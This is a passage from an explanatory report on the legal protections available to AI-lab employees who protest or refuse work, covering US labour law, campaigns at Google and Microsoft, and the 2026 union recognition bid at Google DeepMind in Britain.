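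She can lower the risk by declining only the signature and continuing to do the rest of her job. She should also say in writing which promise the launch would break, and offer to sign an accurate statement that the test is unfinished. Her written explanation counts as a report to her manager, so subsection (b) protects it even if she has made a reasonable mistake about the law. But the lab could still try to prove that it dismissed her for not signing and would have done so without the report.

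## Petitions, protests and American labour law

If the engineer persuades colleagues to object with her, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 may protect them all. It gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and forbids employers to punish them for it. A petition or a walkout can qualify, and the employees don't have to show that the company broke a law or endangered anyone. But the Act only protects action over their interests as employees, and AI workers mostly protest about what their company's products do to other people.

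### Who can act together

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, treats conduct as concerted if employees act as a group, one of them speaks for the others, or one of them tries to start group action. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a doctor who tweeted about her suspension by a medical school and asked her followers to amplify her voice. The Board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, concluded that the Act protected the tweets. An engineer who tells her manager privately that she doubts a launch probably isn't acting concertedly, but she probably is if she asks on the staff chat who else wants the test finished.

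The law can also protect employees who act on behalf of someone who has left. The NLRB's *American Federation for Children, Inc* (2023) concerned Sarah Raybon, who had asked co-workers to support rehiring a former colleague whose work authorisation was awaiting renewal. A judge found her request unprotected, but the Board disagreed. Staff who petitioned OpenAI to take back the three researchers it dismissed in October would therefore have a good argument for protection.

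The Act does not cover independent contractors, supervisors or managers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act* (2012), an employee is a supervisor, whatever her job title, if she has authority to perform any of twelve functions, such as hiring or transferring staff, and uses independent judgement in doing so. The head of a testing team would often be a supervisor. An engineer who directs only AI agents would not be, because the functions concern authority over other employees.

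Managers are people who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court classed a university's professors as managers because they largely ran its academic affairs. Under this ruling, a safety tester who only sends her results to an advisory panel is probably protected, but if her lab gave her a vote on releases, it could argue that she had become a manager and lost the right to protest with her colleagues.

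A whole company can also fall outside the Board's authority. In February 2026 the Board dropped its case over eight SpaceX engineers dismissed after an open letter criticising Elon Musk. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026) reports that a different agency, which oversees railways and airlines, had claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX because "space transport includes air travel". The law applied by that agency has no equivalent protection for collective protest. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, so an AI researcher there might not be able to use the Act.

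### Protests about what a product does

The main case on "mutual aid or protection" is *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978). A Texas paper company refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter on its property. One part of the newsletter opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution, and another criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employees, holding that they can try to improve their lot as employees through channels outside their relationship with their employer. It also warned that the connection between an activity and employees' interests as employees can become too weak for the activity to count as "mutual aid or protection".

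*Eastex* would easily cover AI workers who lobbied Congress for Grassley's whistleblower bill, because the bill would protect their own jobs. Lobbying for a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to bring under *Eastex*, because the workers would share the benefit, survival, with everyone else.

The Board's lawyers applied the test to a technology company in July 2026, in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*. In May 2024, Microsoft employees and an outside group had launched a petition asking the company to end its contracts to supply Azure, its cloud computing platform, to the Israeli government. It also asked Microsoft to keep Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff safe by protecting pro-Palestinian speech. Later that year, two employees organised a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at the company's headquarters. Security staff repeatedly told them to move to nearby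 public land. They carried on, and Microsoft dismissed them.

The lawyers advised that the dismissals were lawful because the event wasn't for mutual aid or protection. Its invitation linked to campaign materials, which linked to the petition, but the lawyers considered this too indirect to make staff safety one of the event's aims. The workers had also argued that Microsoft's ties with Israel could damage its reputation, then its profits, then their pay. The lawyers rejected this too, citing earlier decisions that the Act doesn't protect efforts to influence a company's product or overall direction. Their advice was given to a regional office and isn't a Board ruling, so it sets no precedent, but it shows which cases the Board's prosecutors will decline to bring.

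A protest with mixed aims can still qualify for protection under current law. In *Home Depot* (2024), the Board protected an employee who had refused to remove "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) from his work apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racism at his own shop. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, explains that working conditions need only be "an objective" of the protest, even if other objectives matter more. An appeals court refused to enforce the *Home Depot* decision on other grounds, and the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants it overturned.

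Adding a token workplace demand won't be enough, though. In a 2012 case about a Californian newspaper, a federal appeals court said that employees can't protect an unprotected goal by "tossing a wage claim in" with it. The journalists mainly wanted to stop the owner from interfering in the news, which is fairly similar to an AI researcher wanting a say in a model's release.

The government's view of such protests also changes with the administration. In 2020 the Board's prosecutors accused Google of illegally dismissing two employees to suppress activism, according to CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say*. The dispute arose partly from protests over selling cloud services to American immigration authorities. Google settled with six current and former employees, according to Reuters' *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration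 cloud deal* (2022), so the judge never decided whether that protest was protected. Hugh Murray, a lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, thinks a Board under another administration could see the Microsoft protest differently.

If thirty employees in the skipped-test example signed a petition asking only for the launch to wait, the lab could call it an attempt to influence its product. Their case would be much stronger if they also asked for enough staff to finish the tests and a promise that nobody would be punished for declining to sign the release. These are complaints about workload and discipline, which testers have good reason to make when they have just been told to approve unfinished work. The workplace demands should be in the petition itself, as the Microsoft case shows.

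California separately forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. That law could help an employee who signs a public petition for AI legislation in her own time, even if the petition has nothing to do with her working conditions. It would probably help less with a protest inside the office against the company's contracts.

### How a group loses protection

Employees can lose the Act's protection by attacking their employer's product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of ten technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. To stay protected, an AI worker who tells customers that a model is dangerous therefore needs to connect this to a dispute about her work and avoid reckless or knowingly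 false claims. Even then, the Act doesn't give her a general right to publish test results.

Occupying a workplace is riskier still. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court held that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized two of its factory buildings, even though it had first broken the law by refusing to deal with their union. A short, peaceful stoppage on company property may be protected, depending on how long it lasts and how much it disrupts other people, but staff who stay in an executive's office after being told to leave have a very weak case.

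Employees can stop work altogether, but the Act generally doesn't protect a partial strike, in which a group keeps collecting pay while refusing the tasks they dislike. Under California's whistleblower law, however, the safest way to refuse is to decline only to sign. If thirty testers did that together, they would need to rely on the state's protection for refusing illegal acts. The Act would protect a full strike if its aims qualified, although an employer can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions.

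### The Labor Board in late 2026

A dismissed worker can't sue under the Act herself, but she can file a charge with a regional office of the Board, usually within six months. The Board's lawyers then investigate at no cost to her. If they decline to prosecute, she can't appeal to a court. If they prosecute and win, the Board can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, but can't award punitive damages. Under *Thryv*, a 2022 decision, the company must also pay for the direct and foreseeable financial harm it caused, which might include shares that would have vested.

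For most of 2025 the Board couldn't decide cases because President Trump had removed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, leaving it without the three members it needs. Pierson-Scheinberg's *Top Five Labor Law Developments Of 2025* notes that the acting general counsel also withdrew earlier guidance on protected concerted activity that year. The Board regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, when two new members took office. However, an appeals court held in December 2025 that presidents may remove members without cause, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026), so the Board's independence is doubtful.

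Republicans have had a 3–1 majority on the NLRB since August. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) lists the decisions that Carey, the board's general counsel, wants to challenge or revisit, including *Thryv* and *McLaren Macomb* (2023). *McLaren Macomb* makes it illegal even to offer an employee an exit agreement that broadly waives her rights under the Act. It could help departing AI researchers who aren't supervisors or managers, since it applies whether or not they sign.

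Most of these decisions remain binding until the Board overturns them. The Board has already ended one set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Employers can therefore dismiss an employee who loses her temper at a meeting about a launch more easily than they could a year ago.

### Five campaigns

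The best-known campaigns by AI and cloud workers have had little to do with their own pay or conditions.

| Campaign | Demand | Workers involved | Company response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage | About 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations | Discussed the contract with staff | Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons |
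| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | Cancel a cloud contract with Israel and address harassment of staff | Sit-ins at three offices | Dismissed or suspended about 50 people, by the workers' count | The contract continued |
| No Azure for Apartheid, Microsoft, 2024–25 | End cloud contracts with the Israeli government | A petition, disrupted events and an office sit-in | Dismissed protesters; ordered an outside review after press reports | Microsoft withdrew some services from one military unit |
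| Letter on classified work, Google, 2026 | Refuse classified Pentagon work | More than 600 signatures | Went ahead | The Pentagon can use Google's models for classified work |
| Pacing the Frontier, several companies, July 2026 | Slow the development of frontier AI | More than 1,100 signatures | Several chief executives backed a slower pace in September | No binding limit |

The strongest evidence that employees changed a company's decision comes from Maven. In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract the following year. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Within a week Google published its AI principles, which included the pledge on weapons. Some of the backlash came from academics and the press, but Google's own staff had started it.

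The Nimbus protesters had less success with more disruptive methods. Nine were arrested at offices in New York and California on 16 April 2024, and Google started dismissing people the next day, according to HR Dive. The company said they had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened. In their charge to the Labor Board, quoted by National Review, the protesters called the protest peaceful and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". They had a better argument for that connection than the organisers of the Microsoft vigil. Their demands covered harassment and a mental health crisis among staff, according to a judge's summary of one worker's allegations in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026).

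The Board does not appear to have ruled on the Nimbus charge. The NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* lists the case as closed without giving a reason, although the Board's page for the case has listed it as open. One fired engineer, Joelle Skaf, sued Google separately. JNS's *Judge allows retaliation claims in ex-Google employee’s lawsuit over Israel protest* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge let her retaliation claim go ahead but dismissed her whistleblower claim. He found that she hadn't plausibly alleged that she reasonably believed Google was breaking laws against genocide, or that she had told the company its conduct was illegal. He said Google might still succeed later with its defence that the protest was political and disruptive.

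The workers' influence at Microsoft is hard to separate from that of journalists. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later. Protesters then camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company dismissed four employees. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, and credited The Guardian's reporting.

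The review began before the office sit-in, so the sit-in can't have caused it. However, the campaign had been drawing attention to these contracts for more than a year, and The Guardian's reporting relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources at the company. Employees may have influenced the decision more by supplying evidence than by protesting. Microsoft conceded far less than the campaign wanted, since it kept other contracts with Israel.

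The effect of *Pacing the Frontier* is even harder to isolate. Amodei and other executives called for slower development two months after the letter, but by then they had also seen the attack on Hugging Face and the reaction to Coxon's resignation. The letter asked for something many executives could support in principle, as long as their competitors slowed down too.

### What moved the companies

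Contract size is one plausible difference between the campaigns. Maven was reportedly worth at least $9 million to Google at first, while Nimbus was a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon. The $9 million understates what Google gave up, because executives expected Maven to lead to larger military contracts. Still, letting a small contract expire is easier than breaking a large one halfway through.

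The share of staff who object probably matters more than the number. Nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000 signed the Maven petition. By 2026 Google's parent company employed roughly 190,000 people, so 600 signatures came to about 0.3%. Those 600 could still have had a lot of influence if they had included most of the people needed for the classified work, as a few engineers did in 2018 when they delayed Google's military cloud business by refusing to build one feature.

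Evidence that the company is breaking its own rules also seems to help. Smith could present Microsoft's decision as enforcing its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, without agreeing with the protesters about Israel. Google employees had no such rule to cite in their 2026 letter, because the company had already dropped its pledge on weapons.

These five cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to prove what makes a campaign succeed. In 2018 technology companies were competing hard for staff, but by 2024 they had laid off many thousands of people and could more easily ignore employees' threats to quit. Executives had also become keener on military work.

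Persuading one company to drop a project may not stop the project. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers after Google left. Workers who only want to avoid taking part can count a withdrawal like Google's as a success, but those who want to prevent a use of AI also need competitors or the government to agree.

### What a union could bargain over

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, which undid much of what the Maven protesters had won. Its executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Because the promise was only company policy, Google didn't need its employees' agreement to change it. A union contract could have made the change harder, but American law makes it difficult for a union to get a contract term that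 restricts what a company builds.

Once a union is recognised, the employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from optional ones, which either side may raise but neither may insist on. The employer had refused to sign any contract unless employees could vote on its final offer before a strike. The Court ruled that it could propose this but couldn't hold up the whole agreement over it.

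*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) shows why employers usually don't have to bargain over product decisions. A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home in Brooklyn and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The Court listed "product type and design" among the choices that affect employment only indirectly. That group would very likely include a lab's decision to sell a model to the army or to release one before a test is finished.

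A union could still insist on bargaining over much of what happens to workers who object. Discipline, workload and transfers are conditions of employment, so the union could demand a clause protecting people who decline weapons work. It couldn't force the lab to finish the biological test, but if testers could refuse to sign without risking their jobs, the lab might find it harder to launch without the test.

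A company may also voluntarily agree in a union contract to limit its products. That promise would be stronger than Google's AI principles, because the union could go to arbitration or court if the company broke it. But the protection would last only as long as the contract, and the company could refuse to include the promise in the next one.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

Few American AI engineers have worked under a union contract. About 3% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all employees. The Alphabet Workers Union, launched in January 2021 at Google's parent company, tried to overcome this by organising without first winning recognition. It is part of the Communications Workers of America and accepts contractors as well as direct employees.

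The union can't require Google to bargain over the conditions of its direct employees because it isn't recognised as their representative, but it can still use rights under the Act that don't depend on recognition. In 2024 a Google executive told staff not to comment on the government's antitrust case against the company, and the union filed a charge with the Board. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced a settlement that protected the right of all Google workers, including non-members, to speak about the case.

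It has gone further with contractors, who do much of the less prestigious work on Google's products. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) describes a group of 118 writers, designers and launch coordinators employed through the consulting firm Accenture, some of whom had helped improve the answers of Google's AI chatbot. While they were trying to unionise, more than 70% learned that they would lose their jobs, and the union accused Google of retaliation. The group won its union election that year and its first contract in December 2024, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*.

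Google maintains that it doesn't employ these workers and so has no duty to bargain with them. The Board ruled on 8 April 2026 that Google and Accenture were joint employers and that Google had illegally refused to bargain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). In a statement carried by The Stand (2026), the union accused Google of repeatedly reorganising its operations to avoid that finding.

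The ruling has not yet led Google to bargain with the union. Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) reports that Google and the union have taken the ruling to different appeals courts, and that the result may depend on which court hears the case. According to OnLabor, the Board had also found in an earlier dispute that Google jointly employed a group of YouTube contractors in Texas who had voted unanimously for the union. Those workers lost their jobs in early 2024, when their employer's contract with Google ended, before they had a union contract.

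## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff want to use a British legal procedure that could force Google to bargain with two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If they succeed, DeepMind would be the first frontier AI developer with a recognised union. But most of their demands concern what Google supplies to armed forces, which is outside the narrow range of subjects that British law compels employers to bargain over.

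### From the dropped pledge to a formal application

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said that management had ignored two staff petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that the communications team gave empty answers to questions at staff meetings.

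In April 2026, reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon prompted CWU members at DeepMind to vote on seeking union recognition, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Of those members, 98% were in favor. The figure doesn't cover other employees, because the staff as a whole had not voted, as Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union's statement in May didn't give the number of votes.

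In early May, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote to the head of Google UK and gave the company ten working days to recognise both unions or agree to mediated talks. On 19 May, Google refused recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. Under the statutory procedure, this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

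The CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). By November Chadfield was complaining that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as box-ticking. Google spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith throughout. Employers ordinarily send such staff to recognition talks, so their presence doesn't show bad faith. But these staff probably had no authority over Google's military contracts, the reason many employees wanted a union.

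On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition. The organisers expected a ballot within months, and that same day they emailed all of DeepMind's British staff to urge them to vote.

### What the staff want

The campaign has four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries;
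- the return of the dropped pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

These are unusual aims for a recognition campaign. An earlier campaign by the same unions across Google UK was about layoffs, reorganisations, pay and appraisals, according to Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*.

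The disagreement about military work is partly about who enforces the limits. In April a Google spokeswoman said the company supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Engadget, citing The Information, reports that the Pentagon agreements contain similar limits but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions. The wording therefore does little to reassure staff who don't trust the Pentagon. Some would object even if Google could enforce the limits. One employee told Computer Weekly that AI used only for administration would still make what the employee called Israel's genocide cheaper and faster.

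An ethics body could help with the first problem if Google let it see the contracts and how customers used the models, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who opposes all military use. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the union might also win staff a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Google's position and the staff who disagree

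Google declined the unions' request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to its statement in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It has also said that it values constructive dialogue with employees and respects their right to make an informed decision about joining a union. Steinhorn, who spoke to two union supporters at DeepMind, reports that the company first argued that unions were undemocratic, and now argues that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts.

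Some staff oppose the union. Hewett said the company had listened to them as well as to the organisers, but none of these opponents seems to have explained their reasons publicly, so we can only guess at them. They may support Google's defence work, prefer to negotiate their own pay, or share the campaign's aims but doubt that a union would achieve them. Nobody outside the company can tell how many opponents there are, and the organisers are easier to find because they seek publicity.

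### How the Committee decides

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made some stages of statutory recognition easier for unions from April 2026. The DeepMind unions applied seven months later, so the easier rules apply to them.

The Committee first decides whether to accept the application. The unions must have asked the employer for recognition in writing without reaching an agreement, and at least 10% of the staff they want to represent must be members. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that until April the unions also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition. The new Act removed that requirement and lets ministers lower the 10% threshold to as little as 2%.

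The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Part 1 Application Form* (2026) includes a question about previous applications. Once the Committee accepts an application, the same unions generally can't bring another for substantially the same staff for three years. The Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the CWU and Unite against Google UK. The earlier application would block the new one only if the Committee had accepted it and it had covered much the same staff.

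The next stage settles the bargaining unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the Committee invites the two sides to agree on one and decides for them if they can't. It must mainly consider whether the unit is compatible with effective management. In *Kwik-Fit v Central Arbitration Committee* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the Committee should start with the union's proposed unit, which only has to be appropriate, even if the employer can suggest a better one.

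The unions want to represent about 1,000 people in product-focused roles at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny, though Steinhorn puts the figure at 1,200. Google might argue for a larger unit, since it has about 7,000 other employees in Britain. The Committee tests the application again if the unit changes. If it chose a unit of 8,000, the unions would need 800 members instead of 100 and would have to win over thousands of people who had never worked on a frontier model.

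If more than half of the unit are already union members, the Committee normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. It did this in April for a group of transport workers at Culina Logistics. The organisers at DeepMind expect a ballot, which suggests they have signed up fewer than half of the staff.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would be voting soon, but she didn't cite a decision by the Central Arbitration Committee. No order for a ballot at DeepMind was publicly known by early December. The Committee may not have finished the first stage, since it took four weeks to reach its *Acceptance Decision* (2026) on security and reception staff at the contractor OCS.

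A full case can take much longer. The rail union RMT applied to represent staff at Premier Rail Services on 22 April and won recognition on 3 September, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). At that speed, the DeepMind unions would have a result in late March 2027. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and on 1 June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared that it wasn't entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

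### The ballot arithmetic

An independent person runs the ballot, and the employer has to give the union reasonable access to the voters. A union now wins if more people vote for recognition than against it. Before April, the votes for recognition also had to come from at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit, so not voting helped the employer.

| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed under the 10% test | 100 | 120 |
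| Votes cast if half the staff take part | 500 | 600 |
| Votes needed to win under the current rule | 251 | 301 |
| Votes needed under the old 40% rule | 400 | 480 |

If half the staff had voted, the old rule would have required 80% of them to support the union. If only 30% had voted, the union couldn't have won even with every vote. Now, if 300 people vote in a unit of 1,000, 151 votes are enough. Staff who want to defeat the union therefore have to vote against it rather than abstain.

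A win with 151 votes would give the union the same legal rights as a win with 900, but Google would have less reason to fear a strike by the union's members. That is a good reason to want a high turnout, and Steinhorn reports that the organisers hope more than half of the staff will vote. If the union loses, it generally has to wait three years before trying again.

Another part of the Employment Rights Act may help the organisers. Since 30 October, unions have been able to request workplace access to recruit members. Zaobao's *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员* reports that the employer then has eight weeks to agree terms with the union, after which the Committee can set them. An employer that keeps refusing access risks a fine of up to £500,000.

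Google has signed an access agreement with a different union, Prospect, which lets the union hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement excludes DeepMind, where UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* says a separate arrangement is likely. Google hasn't recognised Prospect, so the agreement shouldn't affect the DeepMind application. A recognition agreement with another union could have blocked the application if it covered any of the same staff.

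### What Google would have to discuss

If the union wins, it and Google have 30 working days to agree how they will bargain. If they can't agree, even with the Committee's help, the Committee can impose a procedure with the force of a contract. A court can then order Google to follow the procedure, which involves meeting the union and exchanging proposals. The court can't order Google to accept a proposal or to pay the union damages.

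An imposed bargaining procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays. Google's lawyers are therefore right about what the law can force the company to discuss, and the unions know this. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on the same three subjects. Google could agree to discuss ethics as well, but it could also refuse indefinitely. American law is more useful to a union here because it also requires employers to bargain over discipline and transfers.

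Judges have read the three subjects fairly generously. In *BALPA v Jet2* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that an airline had to negotiate with its pilots' union over rosters, although the airline had argued that rosters weren't contractual terms about hours or holidays. The DeepMind unions might use this to argue that they can bargain over the salary and bonus of someone who declines a military project, because that concerns pay. A court would have to read the law much more broadly to include the right to refuse itself, because that right concerns what a researcher works on rather than when. It couldn't plausibly include Google's choice of customers.

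A recognised union can also ask for information it needs for bargaining and appoint safety representatives, and the employer must consult it over large redundancies. None of these rights would get it a copy of the Pentagon contract. The information must concern subjects on which the employer recognises the union, and safety representatives deal with hazards to staff.

The union could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse work. But if 1,200 people earned an average of £200,000, giving up a 1% rise would save Google only £2.4 million a year. Executives who consider military work strategically important would hardly change their minds for that amount.

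Bad publicity may worry Google more. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits what the union can influence, but suggests that the union could still embarrass Google or give it a reason to slow its investment in Britain. The risk of a slowdown could weaken the union, because ministers who want the investment might side with Google. The publicity around Sofia Liguori's resignation seems to have won more from Google than the talks did, including the concessions on its lifetime ban on criticism.

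### Research strikes

DeepMind staff have talked about a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. They haven't called one. The developer who spoke to The National said staff would discuss it if Google ignored them in negotiations.

British workers can strike without a recognised union, but the law protects them only if a union organises the strike. Strikes usually break employment contracts, and the employer could otherwise sue the union for encouraging the breach. The union is immune if it wins a ballot of the members involved, gives the employer ten days' notice and is acting in a "trade dispute". The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and must relate wholly or mainly to subjects listed in a 1992 Act, such as terms of employment, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition.

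In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the Cup Final from being shown in South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal banned the action because it wasn't a trade dispute. However, Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts, and that a dispute over the BBC's refusal might have qualified as a trade dispute. The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse closely resembles that term.

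In a 1982 case about a tanker's crew, Lord Cross said that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms by demanding that the employer write the union's cause into the contracts. DeepMind staff could answer that their demand is about their own jobs, because it would let each researcher decline particular tasks. A 2003 House of Lords decision supports this argument. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive boy, and the court held that a dispute over whether they had to teach him concerned their terms of employment.

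The DeepMind unions could therefore probably call a lawful strike for the right to refuse, although the law wouldn't require Google to bargain over that right. Their legal case for striking to end the military contracts would be much weaker.

| Demand | Would imposed bargaining cover it? | Would a strike over it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| End Israeli and American military use | No | Probably not |
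| Restore the weapons pledge | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless its main job were to deal with staff's own working conditions |
| Give staff an individual right to refuse | No, except perhaps the pay of those who refuse | Probably, if this were the main aim |

A strike over all four demands would raise the question of which one mattered most. In *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers refused to connect a new private competitor to British Telecom's network and said they were protecting their jobs. The Court of Appeal decided that the dispute was mainly about government policy. Google could make a similar argument by quoting the campaign's statements, which mostly condemn the company's military contracts. The unions would be safer balloting only on the right to refuse, or on recognition if Google still withheld it.

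If the action is lawful, Google can't dismiss people for taking part, however long the action lasts, but it may still refuse to pay them. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer spent five weeks doing all his work except answering councillors' questions. The council had warned that it wouldn't accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal let it withhold all his pay. Researchers who refused to improve Gemini but kept up their other duties could also lose their whole salaries.

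DeepMind employees would be much more exposed if they took industrial action without a union's backing, because employees dismissed during unofficial action generally can't claim unfair dismissal. For example, if thirty researchers agreed in a private chat to stop improving Gemini, they would be taking that risk.

A research strike would also be hard to measure. Managers notice quickly when train drivers stop work, but a researcher who produces no improvement in a month may be striking or may have had a bad month. Google could therefore find it difficult to decide whose pay to cut. A short strike might also cause no visible harm, so the researchers would need to continue until Gemini fell behind its competitors.

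Steinhorn's sources believe they have a lot of bargaining power because DeepMind worries about losing people. Some Google workers told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position since 2018. That may be true of Google workers in general, but a company can cut thousands of jobs while trying hard to keep a few hundred researchers. Liguori thinks AI companies couldn't withstand a strike, but she told Steinhorn that the staff weren't close to one.

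Bot Mutiny reports that the organisers hope British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy the campaign. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were already interested in organising, partly because they worried about who would control the company. A union at a lab whose staff mainly feared a catastrophe would face the same limits. It couldn't force the lab to bargain over whether to release a model, though it might lawfully strike for a tester's right not to approve one.

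### What a union could do for the colleague in London

In the skipped-test example, a union could complete neither a strike ballot with ten days' notice nor a recognition claim before the launch.

The colleague could still get useful help by joining a union on her own. Any worker in Britain can take a union official into a disciplinary hearing, even if the employer doesn't recognise a union. Unions often pay for members' legal advice, though many only do so after a period of membership. Because she would have only seven days to seek interim relief, she would do better to join before she objects.
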